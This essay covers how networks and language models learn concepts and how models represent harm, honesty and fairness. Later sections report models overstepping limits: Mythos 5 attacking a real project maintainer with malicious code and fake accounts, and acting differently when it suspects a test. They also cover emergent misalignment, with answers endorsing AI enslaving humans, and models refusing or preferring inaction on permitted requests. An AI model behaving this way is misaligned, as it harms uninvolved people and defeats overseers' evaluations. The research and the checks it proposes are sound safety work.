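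In 2019, Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli used a simplified network to explain mathematically why broad distinctions are learned before finer ones. The time it takes to learn a distinction is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, where *s* measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the data. Suppose a network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. Then *s* is √3, or about 1.73, for the difference between animals and plants, and 1 for the difference between the canary and the salmon. The network therefore learns to tell animals from plants in roughly 58% of the time it takes to learn to tell the canary from the salmon.

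Their network learns each distinction slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This looks like a series of stages from outside, although the network learns the same way throughout.

Networks that predict words can follow the same order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that they learn broader categories faster, and suggests that they separate verbs from other words before they distinguish tenses. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (2026), Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained a transformer on an artificial language with nested categories. It had learned the broadest categories by step 24,000, their halves by step 69,000 and their quarters by step 134,000. Until then it over-generalized, treating words as interchangeable when they weren't.

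They contrast this with studies in which children learn to use individual verbs, such as "kick", before they form a general pattern. Children don't learn nouns in the network's order either. Most children say "dog" before they say "animal" or "poodle", and the child Vygotsky described learned "chair" easily but not "furniture". A child may still treat pieces of furniture alike before having a word for them, so the findings from infants and from early words could both be right.

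Networks don't always start with the broadest pattern. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) used an artificial grammar with several levels, in which each hidden symbol can be written in *m* different ways. The network learned the rules closest to the visible words first. By one estimate, each further level needs *m* times as much data as the one before, because it leaves fainter traces in the text. In both artificial languages, the network probably first learned whatever left the strongest trace, as the mathematics of Saxe and his colleagues would predict.

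### Following language models through pretraining

Researchers often use a *crosscoder* to follow concepts through the training of a real language model. This is a sparse autoencoder that represents several checkpoints at once with one list of features, so researchers can see when each feature appears.

Three studies applied this method or others to Pythia models of different sizes: *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025), *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025), and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026). Together they give a rough timeline.

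| Training step | What changes | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 128 to 256 | Predictions come closest to the plain frequency of each word, then move away | Wang and colleagues |
| About 1,000 | Most features start to form | Ge and colleagues |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | Features that respond to the preceding word appear | Ge and colleagues |
| About 2,000 | Accuracy at matching verbs to subjects passes 90% and levels off | Bayazit and colleagues |
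| 2,000 to 143,000 | More abstract grammatical features gain influence | Bayazit and colleagues |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Most features for repeated sequences and wider context appear | Ge and colleagues |

During training, a model shifts from surface statistics towards more abstract features. The shift starts in the first 1% of training and continues long afterwards, with no single transition point. Ge and colleagues found that some features formed abruptly and others gradually. They also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

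Bayazit and colleagues report the result most relevant to Vygotsky's question, because they found that the model Pythia changed internally while its answers stayed about equally good. Early in training, the features that helped Pythia match verbs to subjects included detectors for "man", "woman" and the ending "-ans". Later features responded to plural nouns for people, prepositions and nouns formed from verbs.

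Early in training, some features in BLOOM, a multilingual model, worked in only one language. Accuracy had levelled off by 55 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but by 341 billion, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most influential features, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand and mostly approximated each feature's influence. They also found early features harder to interpret, which could exaggerate the change. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) found that, across seven models, preserving a model's predictions took substantially less of its internal activity than reconstructing that activity did. Some of the features that researchers follow through training may therefore have little effect on what the model writes.

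Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, seem to have found the opposite order. They recorded which nouns GPT-2 predicted after phrases such as "gave it to the" and "walked to the" at 450 checkpoints during training. Its predictions for verbs of giving and verbs of motion began to differ about 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within either group did. For two other groups of verbs, both changes began together. In a simple count of which words occur near each verb, differences between individual verbs appeared first.

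The two results are compatible, because a category can be abstract in two ways. It can cover many words, as "verbs of motion" does, or apply across surface forms, as a feature shared by English and French does. GPT-2 could learn its verb groups early from the nouns that tend to follow each verb. Models seem to learn such broad categories quickly, and to take much longer to make them independent of particular words and languages.

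Wang and colleagues studied what drives these changes. For 12 properties of words, such as part of speech, they measured how strongly the training loss depended on the directions that a probe had found. This sensitivity reached its first peak before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller of their two models and for 9 in the larger. But the result depends on how the sensitivity is dated. When they used the point where half of its total had accumulated, only four properties in each model showed this order.

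Each property had one curve per layer, and about 45% of these curves had more than one peak, so learning a property often isn't a single event. The smaller model also showed a delay between having information and using it. A probe's ability to read whether a subject was singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, but the model's own grammar improved fastest around step 1,400. Probes could still read word frequencies after the model's predictions had moved away from those frequencies, which recalls Vygotsky's view that older forms of thinking survive under newer ones.

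### Whether networks pass through Vygotsky's stages

In Vygotsky's account, children develop concepts through conversation with adults and through tasks that require those concepts. During pretraining, the model gets no replies, and the text doesn't change in response to its mistakes. The studies of Pythia, BLOOM and GPT-2 covered only pretraining, so they can't show what the tasks and feedback of post-training add.

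Grokking suggests that a general method can arise without conversation or a new problem. The network already got every training answer right, and weight decay still pushed it towards a better method. This is evidence that Vygotsky's conditions aren't necessary for every learner, at least for a concept as well defined as addition.

*Learning concepts is dirty work*, a blog post by a teacher, compares grokking with the work of Jean Piaget, another psychologist of child development. Piaget poured juice from one glass into another of a different shape. Some children compared the heights and widths of the glasses to work out which held more juice, but hadn't yet grasped that pouring leaves the amount unchanged. The teacher speculates that children may be forced to look for general ideas because they can't store as many separate facts as a network can.

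A reader's comment on the post describes a possible sign of stages. In some tests, a particular wrong answer becomes more common as children get older, before the right one replaces it. This suggests that the children have learned a mistaken rule, not that they are guessing less. Pythia's early move towards plain word frequencies follows the same pattern. But a network can learn a mistaken rule and later drop it without any change in how it learns.

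The order in which a model learns two abilities doesn't show that one grew out of the other. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of several models, which learned them in much the same order. The models learned combined tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases they learned the combined task before one part, and in three before both. Even the usual order could arise without the combined ability growing out of the simpler ones. A model that gets each of two independent steps right 80% of the time gets both right only 64% of the time, so it would reach a given score later on the combined task than on either step.

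None of these results shows a change of stage in Vygotsky's sense. The shift in Pythia's grammar comes closest. The early, separate detectors for "man", "woman" and "-ans" resemble an associative complex, since each helps with different subjects for its own reason, while the later features cover whole classes of words. But the experiment didn't show that the early detectors formed one category or that the later features developed from them. It also didn't test Vygotsky's main claim, that people form concepts by using words to direct their attention.

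### Whether origin should matter

Vygotsky needed to know how a child's concepts had developed partly because he couldn't observe the child's thinking directly. Their origin was evidence about how that thinking worked, much as a whale's ancestry is evidence that it has lungs. He also expected the difference between concepts and pseudoconcepts to show in use. In his experiments, children often placed one block in two complexes at once and gave it both names, which someone with the concepts would not do.

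If researchers fully understood a network's mechanism, its training history could add nothing to their predictions of its behavior. If someone copies the network's weights to another computer, the copy gives the same answers as the original for the same reasons, even though it has never been through training. It would be strange to say that only the original has concepts. Someone who thinks that training gives internal states their functions might reply that the copy inherits those functions. But the training history often can't settle what a state's function is, as with the long, thin triangle.

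In practice, researchers rarely understand the mechanism this well. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network trained on a single task, and they could recognise the early stages of its method only because they already knew the finished one. A large language model's training history can at least suggest what to test. For example, if a feature for plural nouns started as a detector for "-ans", researchers should check whether it still responds to the surname "Evans".

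## Categories of harm, honesty and fairness

Researchers can test a plural-noun feature on "Evans" because everyone agrees that the surname is not a plural, but people often disagree about new cases of harm, dishonesty or unfairness. These categories are *value-laden*, meaning that applying them involves a moral judgment. Suppose a car dealer says that a car passed its last inspection, without mentioning that this was three years ago. The statement is true, but some people would still call the dealer dishonest, while others would say that the buyer should have asked.

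Language models routinely use categories such as harm, honesty and fairness, for instance to decide which requests to refuse. Post-training ratings determine how a model applies "harmful" to requests like those rated, but no proof checker can correct its use of the word on new kinds of request.

Even exact definitions may not help, because people can disagree about which one to use. Suppose a bank has a program that flags loan applicants who are likely to default. One idea of fairness is that a flag should be equally reliable in every group, so that the same share of flagged people would really default. Another is that people who would repay should run the same risk of a wrongful flag, whichever group they belong to. In 2016, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that these two ideas usually conflict, because

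*W* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*) / *V* × *S*.

Here *W* is the share of good borrowers whom the program wrongly flags, *p* is the share of the group that would default, *V* is the share of flagged people who would default, and *S* is the share of defaulters whom the program flags. Suppose *V* and *S* are 80% in both groups, but *p* is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second. The program then wrongly flags 20% of the good borrowers in the first group and 5% in the second.

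More data about loans can't show which idea of fairness is right. A model that learned "fair" from examples where the groups had equal default rates could have learned either idea, because the same decisions were fair under both.

### Shared concepts and shared values

Most discussion of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, is about values. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts first. In one of their examples, which uses Piaget's glasses of juice, a child who thinks the taller glass holds more may want fair shares as much as an adult does but still disagree about who got more.

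They also cite a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. In their account, the car had no concept of someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. However much its designers had valued pedestrians' safety, the car would not have protected someone it didn't recognise as a pedestrian.

Rane and colleagues argue that using the same words as people is not enough, and they cite an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or a part still attached to a rabbit, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. Rane and colleagues suggest that AI systems should connect words with images and other experience, and clear up misunderstandings through conversation, as people do.

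Concepts and values are unusually easy to separate in the juice example, because the child needs to learn about volume, not fairness. But someone asking whether a cruel joke harms its target, or whether a white lie is dishonest, can't settle the concept before considering values, because deciding what counts as "harm" is partly deciding what matters. People who share a language and culture still argue about such cases, so a model can share one person's concept of harm and disagree with another person.

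### The claim that models cannot generalise

Some alignment researchers go further and argue that today's models lack "strong generalisation", the ability to keep track of what is going on in situations unlike any in their training. They think this matters most for values. If a system only models the world, it can test its concepts against observation and drop the concept of money if its predictions improve without it. But a system that is supposed to protect people has to keep some concept of a person, and it can't learn from observation how to extend that concept to a strange case.

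On this view, people first notice that a situation doesn't fit their usual concepts, then look for concepts that do fit, and then weigh them. Language models are good at weighing concepts but tend to accept whatever description of the situation they are given.

One proponent tried to show this with a disguised version of a story about Diogenes. Plato supposedly defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. In the disguised version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and says that this one isn't human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. A second listener objects that the fellow fits the definition. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the second listener. It recognised the similarity to the original story and said that a plucked bird would have made a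 better argument, but it never considered that the fellow might be one.

This is one answer to one prompt, and most people would probably make the same assumption, since "one of his fellows" normally means a person. With only the description to go on, mistaking the creature for a human is also safer than the opposite mistake. Claude may have a good concept of a human but have trusted a misleading description. A better test would include a clue, such as feathers on the floor, and give the same text to people. The worry behind the example is still reasonable, because someone who wants help with something harmful can describe it in harmless terms.

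The wider claim that models cannot go far beyond their training data is too strong. If it were true, models should fail on new problems of every kind, and the proofs of 2026 and GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games are strong evidence that they don't. Proponents can reply that models pass tests by finding the simplest pattern that works, but this doesn't explain how a model disproved a hypothesis that most experts believed. Still, success in games and proofs doesn't show how well a model generalises "harm" or "fair", which needs separate tests.

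### Probes that learn the wording of harmful requests

Some researchers have proposed using probes to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested what these probes learn. They used open models with 4 to 72 billion weights. They trained each probe on activations from the end of each request, using one set of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. The table shows the range of results across models and training sets.

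| Test | Right answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| New requests from the sets used in training | Either | above 98% |
| Harmful requests from two unfamiliar sets | Harmful | 0% to 43% |
| Requests from an unfamiliar harmless set | Harmless | 79% to 95% |
| Harmful requests edited to make them harmless | Harmless | 8% to 37% |
| The edited requests, reworded | Harmless | 83% to 100% |
| Harmless questions with alarming words | Harmless | 20% to 60% |

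The unfamiliar harmful sets contain only harmful requests, so a probe that calls everything harmless scores zero on them. A score near zero therefore doesn't mean that the probe reversed its rule, as BERT seemed to do on HANS. In training, the harmful requests were mostly questions and the harmless ones were mostly instructions. The unfamiliar harmful requests were also mostly instructions, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would score near zero on them.

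Wang and colleagues made the edited requests by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous content but keep the form of the sentence. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these requests, but mostly stopped when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, so phrasing had been an important clue. The probes also flagged questions such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

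A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, correctly classified between 84% and 100% of new requests from the training sets. A probe can therefore score very well on those sets even if the model has no concept of harm.

The models themselves did much better. When asked directly whether a request was safe, three of them answered correctly between 96.5% and 100% of the time on two harmful and two harmless sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. This is plausible, but they asked the models only about the original requests. The edited requests and the question about Python would have been a better test, because their wording suggests the wrong answer.

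### Judging harm and refusing

A refusal is also weak evidence that a model judges a request to be harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found two directions in models' activations where earlier work had found one. Researchers can calculate such a direction by subtracting one average from another:

*v* = (average *h* for harmful requests) − (average *h* for harmless requests).

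This gives a direction for harmfulness at the last word of the request, and a direction for refusal at the markers that separate the request from the answer.

Zhao and colleagues found that steering activations along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make models refuse without changing their judgment about harm. They also found that a model may internally judge a request harmless but still refuse it. For example, if safety training has taught a model to refuse whenever it sees the word "kill", its refusals can be cruder than its category of harm.

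In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most alike in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in late ones. In some cases, the models' activations registered harmful content while the models were writing it, even though they had not registered the request as harmful. So a model can have information about harm without acting on it.

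The information may be cruder than the word "harmfulness" suggests. Chua and colleagues calculated their directions from 300 harmless prompts, taken from a collection of ordinary chats, and 300 harmful requests from AdvBench, one of the sets where wording misled the probes. A direction that partly followed alarming vocabulary would also respond when the model wrote such vocabulary itself. The steering result is stronger evidence, because steering changed what models said about harm, but steering with a direction for "sounds dangerous" might have the same effect. The natural next step is to repeat the steering with requests that sound dangerous but aren't, or the reverse.

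### Moral judgments that depend on the wording

Another test keeps the facts of a case the same and changes the wording of the question. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to several language models and to hundreds of people in the United States. Most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no". A model could therefore advise against an action when asked whether to take it, but in favor of the same action when asked whether to hold back.

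The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without chatbot training and traced both tendencies to that training. They found the same tendencies in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

A learner that answers "no" to opposite questions isn't applying one standard to the act. This is a more basic fault than a disagreement about values, because we can see that the answers conflict without deciding which is right. The models in the study date from 2024, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones, but the test is easy to repeat. A repeat would also need a human comparison, as the original had, because wording can influence people's moral judgments too.

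### When bad training spreads

The failures so far suggest that a model's category of harm may consist of loosely connected pieces, but *emergent misalignment* is evidence against this. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

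The model's answers to other questions also changed, which would be unexpected if it had learned only a habit of writing flawed code. Something must connect flawed code with the other kinds of bad conduct.

In the same study, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same flawed code, but this time the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class on computer security. This copy did not become broadly misaligned. The assistant's code was identical in both cases, so the form of the code can't explain the difference. The model apparently distinguished between deceiving a user and helping one, as a model with a good concept of harm should.

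Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got the same effect without code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. In a companion study, they took a direction from the activations of one such model and removed it from models trained on different bad advice, which greatly reduced their misaligned answers too. Removing one direction therefore affected many kinds of bad conduct at once.

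It is less clear what the shared representation stands for. Researchers at OpenAI found a feature they called a "toxic persona", which was active in misaligned models and responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The model may have learned to play a villain. Villains in fiction cheat, threaten people and want to rule the world, so a model could group these things because they occur together in stories. That would be closer to Vygotsky's collection than to a concept of wrongdoing. One test would be to compare how the model judges a polite character who keeps promises but poisons the water supply and a rude character who harms nobody. A model with the stereotype should judge the poisoner less bad.

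The spread was also incomplete, since most answers remained normal. A model can have both a unified representation of bad conduct and crude rules about particular words, and either may determine what it does.

### A model that attacked someone it said it would harm

The clearest recent case of a gap between judgment and conduct comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

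In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and it called the people it was attacking "personas". AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the case to find out why. Their method relies on the summaries a model writes of its earlier work when a task becomes too long for its context window.

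1. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the results of its actions.
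4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

They did this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of bounds in more than half of the runs. Even with all 16, it went on preparing or carrying out the attack in every run.

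Then they added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the number of runs in which the model continued fell from 25 of 25 to 3 of 25. The remaining 3 are alarming, but a plain prohibition stopped the model in most runs, which 16 facts about a real victim had failed to do. If the model's judgment about harm had governed its actions, the prohibition would have been unnecessary.

Of the six other models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

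### Three explanations for the gap

The model might have a defective concept of harm, it might have a sound concept that doesn't control its behavior, or it might have believed the whole situation was a test. These explanations predict different results in the replay.

| Explanation | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Defective concept | The model misjudges the attack even when it has the facts | It usually judged correctly after about four clarifications |
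| Belief that the target is part of a test | Evidence of a real victim stops the attack | Sixteen clarifications did not stop it |
| Sound concept that doesn't govern action | The judgment changes with the facts but the action doesn't | The judgment changed and the attacks continued |

The results fit the last explanation best, but they don't fully rule out the others. A model may believe one thing when answering a question and another in the middle of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the runs with all 16 clarifications and asked about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had no good evidence for this.

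The model's arguments were often bad. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they had no access to the training process.

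Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned that a legitimate exercise would never require an attack on an uninvolved person, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. It correctly judged that such an attack would be wrong, but used that judgment as evidence that its target wasn't real instead of as a reason to stop.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation isn't always unreasonable. In separate incidents that Anthropic reviewed in September, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The AISI replay is more damaging because the model continued after the summary contradicted its belief.

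The defective concept is also hard to rule out because Mythos 5 may use one representation of harm to answer questions and another, or none, when it plans an attack, just as Sonnet 4.5 could identify a passage as French and continue it in Spanish. Järviniemi and colleagues worked from the models' written reasoning and answers. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs where the model attacked. Measuring a well-tested harmfulness direction during the other attack runs could show whether the models represented the harm without writing about it.

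A burglar can have the concept of harm and still burgle houses. The reason for the behaviour matters to anyone trying to change it, because more examples of harm might repair a defective concept but would teach nothing to a burglar who already knows what harm is.

### Holding back for different reasons

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 new simulated hacking exercises to see how often the models would attack someone outside the exercise. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when a model didn't complete an attack, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

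| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

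GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack if doing so looked easier. This is Vygotsky's problem applied to conduct instead of sorting, because the two models leave the same people alone for different reasons.

The models' written reasons also need to be read with caution. The newer Claude models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. This suspicion may be why the newer models behaved well. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure may not carry over to real systems. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

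### Training on reasons

Developers have responded partly by giving models reasons as well as rules. Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters. It warns that training on a narrow rule can have wide effects, a worry that emergent misalignment makes credible. For instance, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

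In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company argues that more capable models will need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

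Giving a model reasons for approval could help address the masking argument. Suppose raters approve when a model refuses to explain how to open a neighbour's lock. Their approval is consistent with both a rule against discussing locks and a rule against helping people enter homes that aren't theirs. A stated reason would identify the second rule as the intended one, so the model could learn to help someone who is locked out of their own house. But a model can learn to recite a reason without using it to decide what to do, which would be a new form of what Vygotsky called verbalism.

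Some measurements suggest that training of this kind changes behaviour. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about a short set of principles against acting covertly. Across 26 tests, many unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions in o3, one of the two, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained models also showed more awareness that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness by itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear without that awareness.

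The study also doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. To do that, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same cases and verdicts, give only one copy the explanations, and compare the copies on new cases where the wording suggests one verdict and the reason supports another. The AISI results don't isolate this effect either. The Claude models ranged from attacking frequently to never attacking, but they differed in much more than their training on reasons.

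### Checks before relying on a model's judgment

Anyone can run some useful checks with a chatbot and a few prompts, but other checks require control over the model's surroundings or access to its activations.

1. Write pairs of cases that keep the wording and change the harm, such as killing a process and killing a neighbour, and other pairs that keep the harm and change the wording. The judgment should follow the harm.

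2. Ask each question in both directions, once about acting and once about holding back. For fairness, include cases where the common definitions conflict, and find out which one the model applies.

3. Have several people judge the cases first, without seeing one another's answers. Where they disagree, the model's answer shows whose view it shares and can't count as a mistake.

4. Put the same facts into a question and into a task. If the model calls an action harmful in its answer and takes it in the task, its answers are no guide to its conduct.

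5. Add facts one at a time and note when the judgment changes and when the action changes.

6. When a model holds back, remove the practical obstacles in a sealed simulation and run the task again. Record how often the model suspects a test, and compare its conduct in the runs where it does and doesn't.

7. Compare any probe for harm with a classifier that sees only the words, and test both on sources that neither has trained on. Repeat this after each new round of training.

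The number of runs also matters. If a model never attacks in 25 independent runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as 11%, because a model with that rate would complete 25 runs without attacking about one time in twenty (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). Lowering this upper limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without an attack, and the limit applies only to situations like those in the test.
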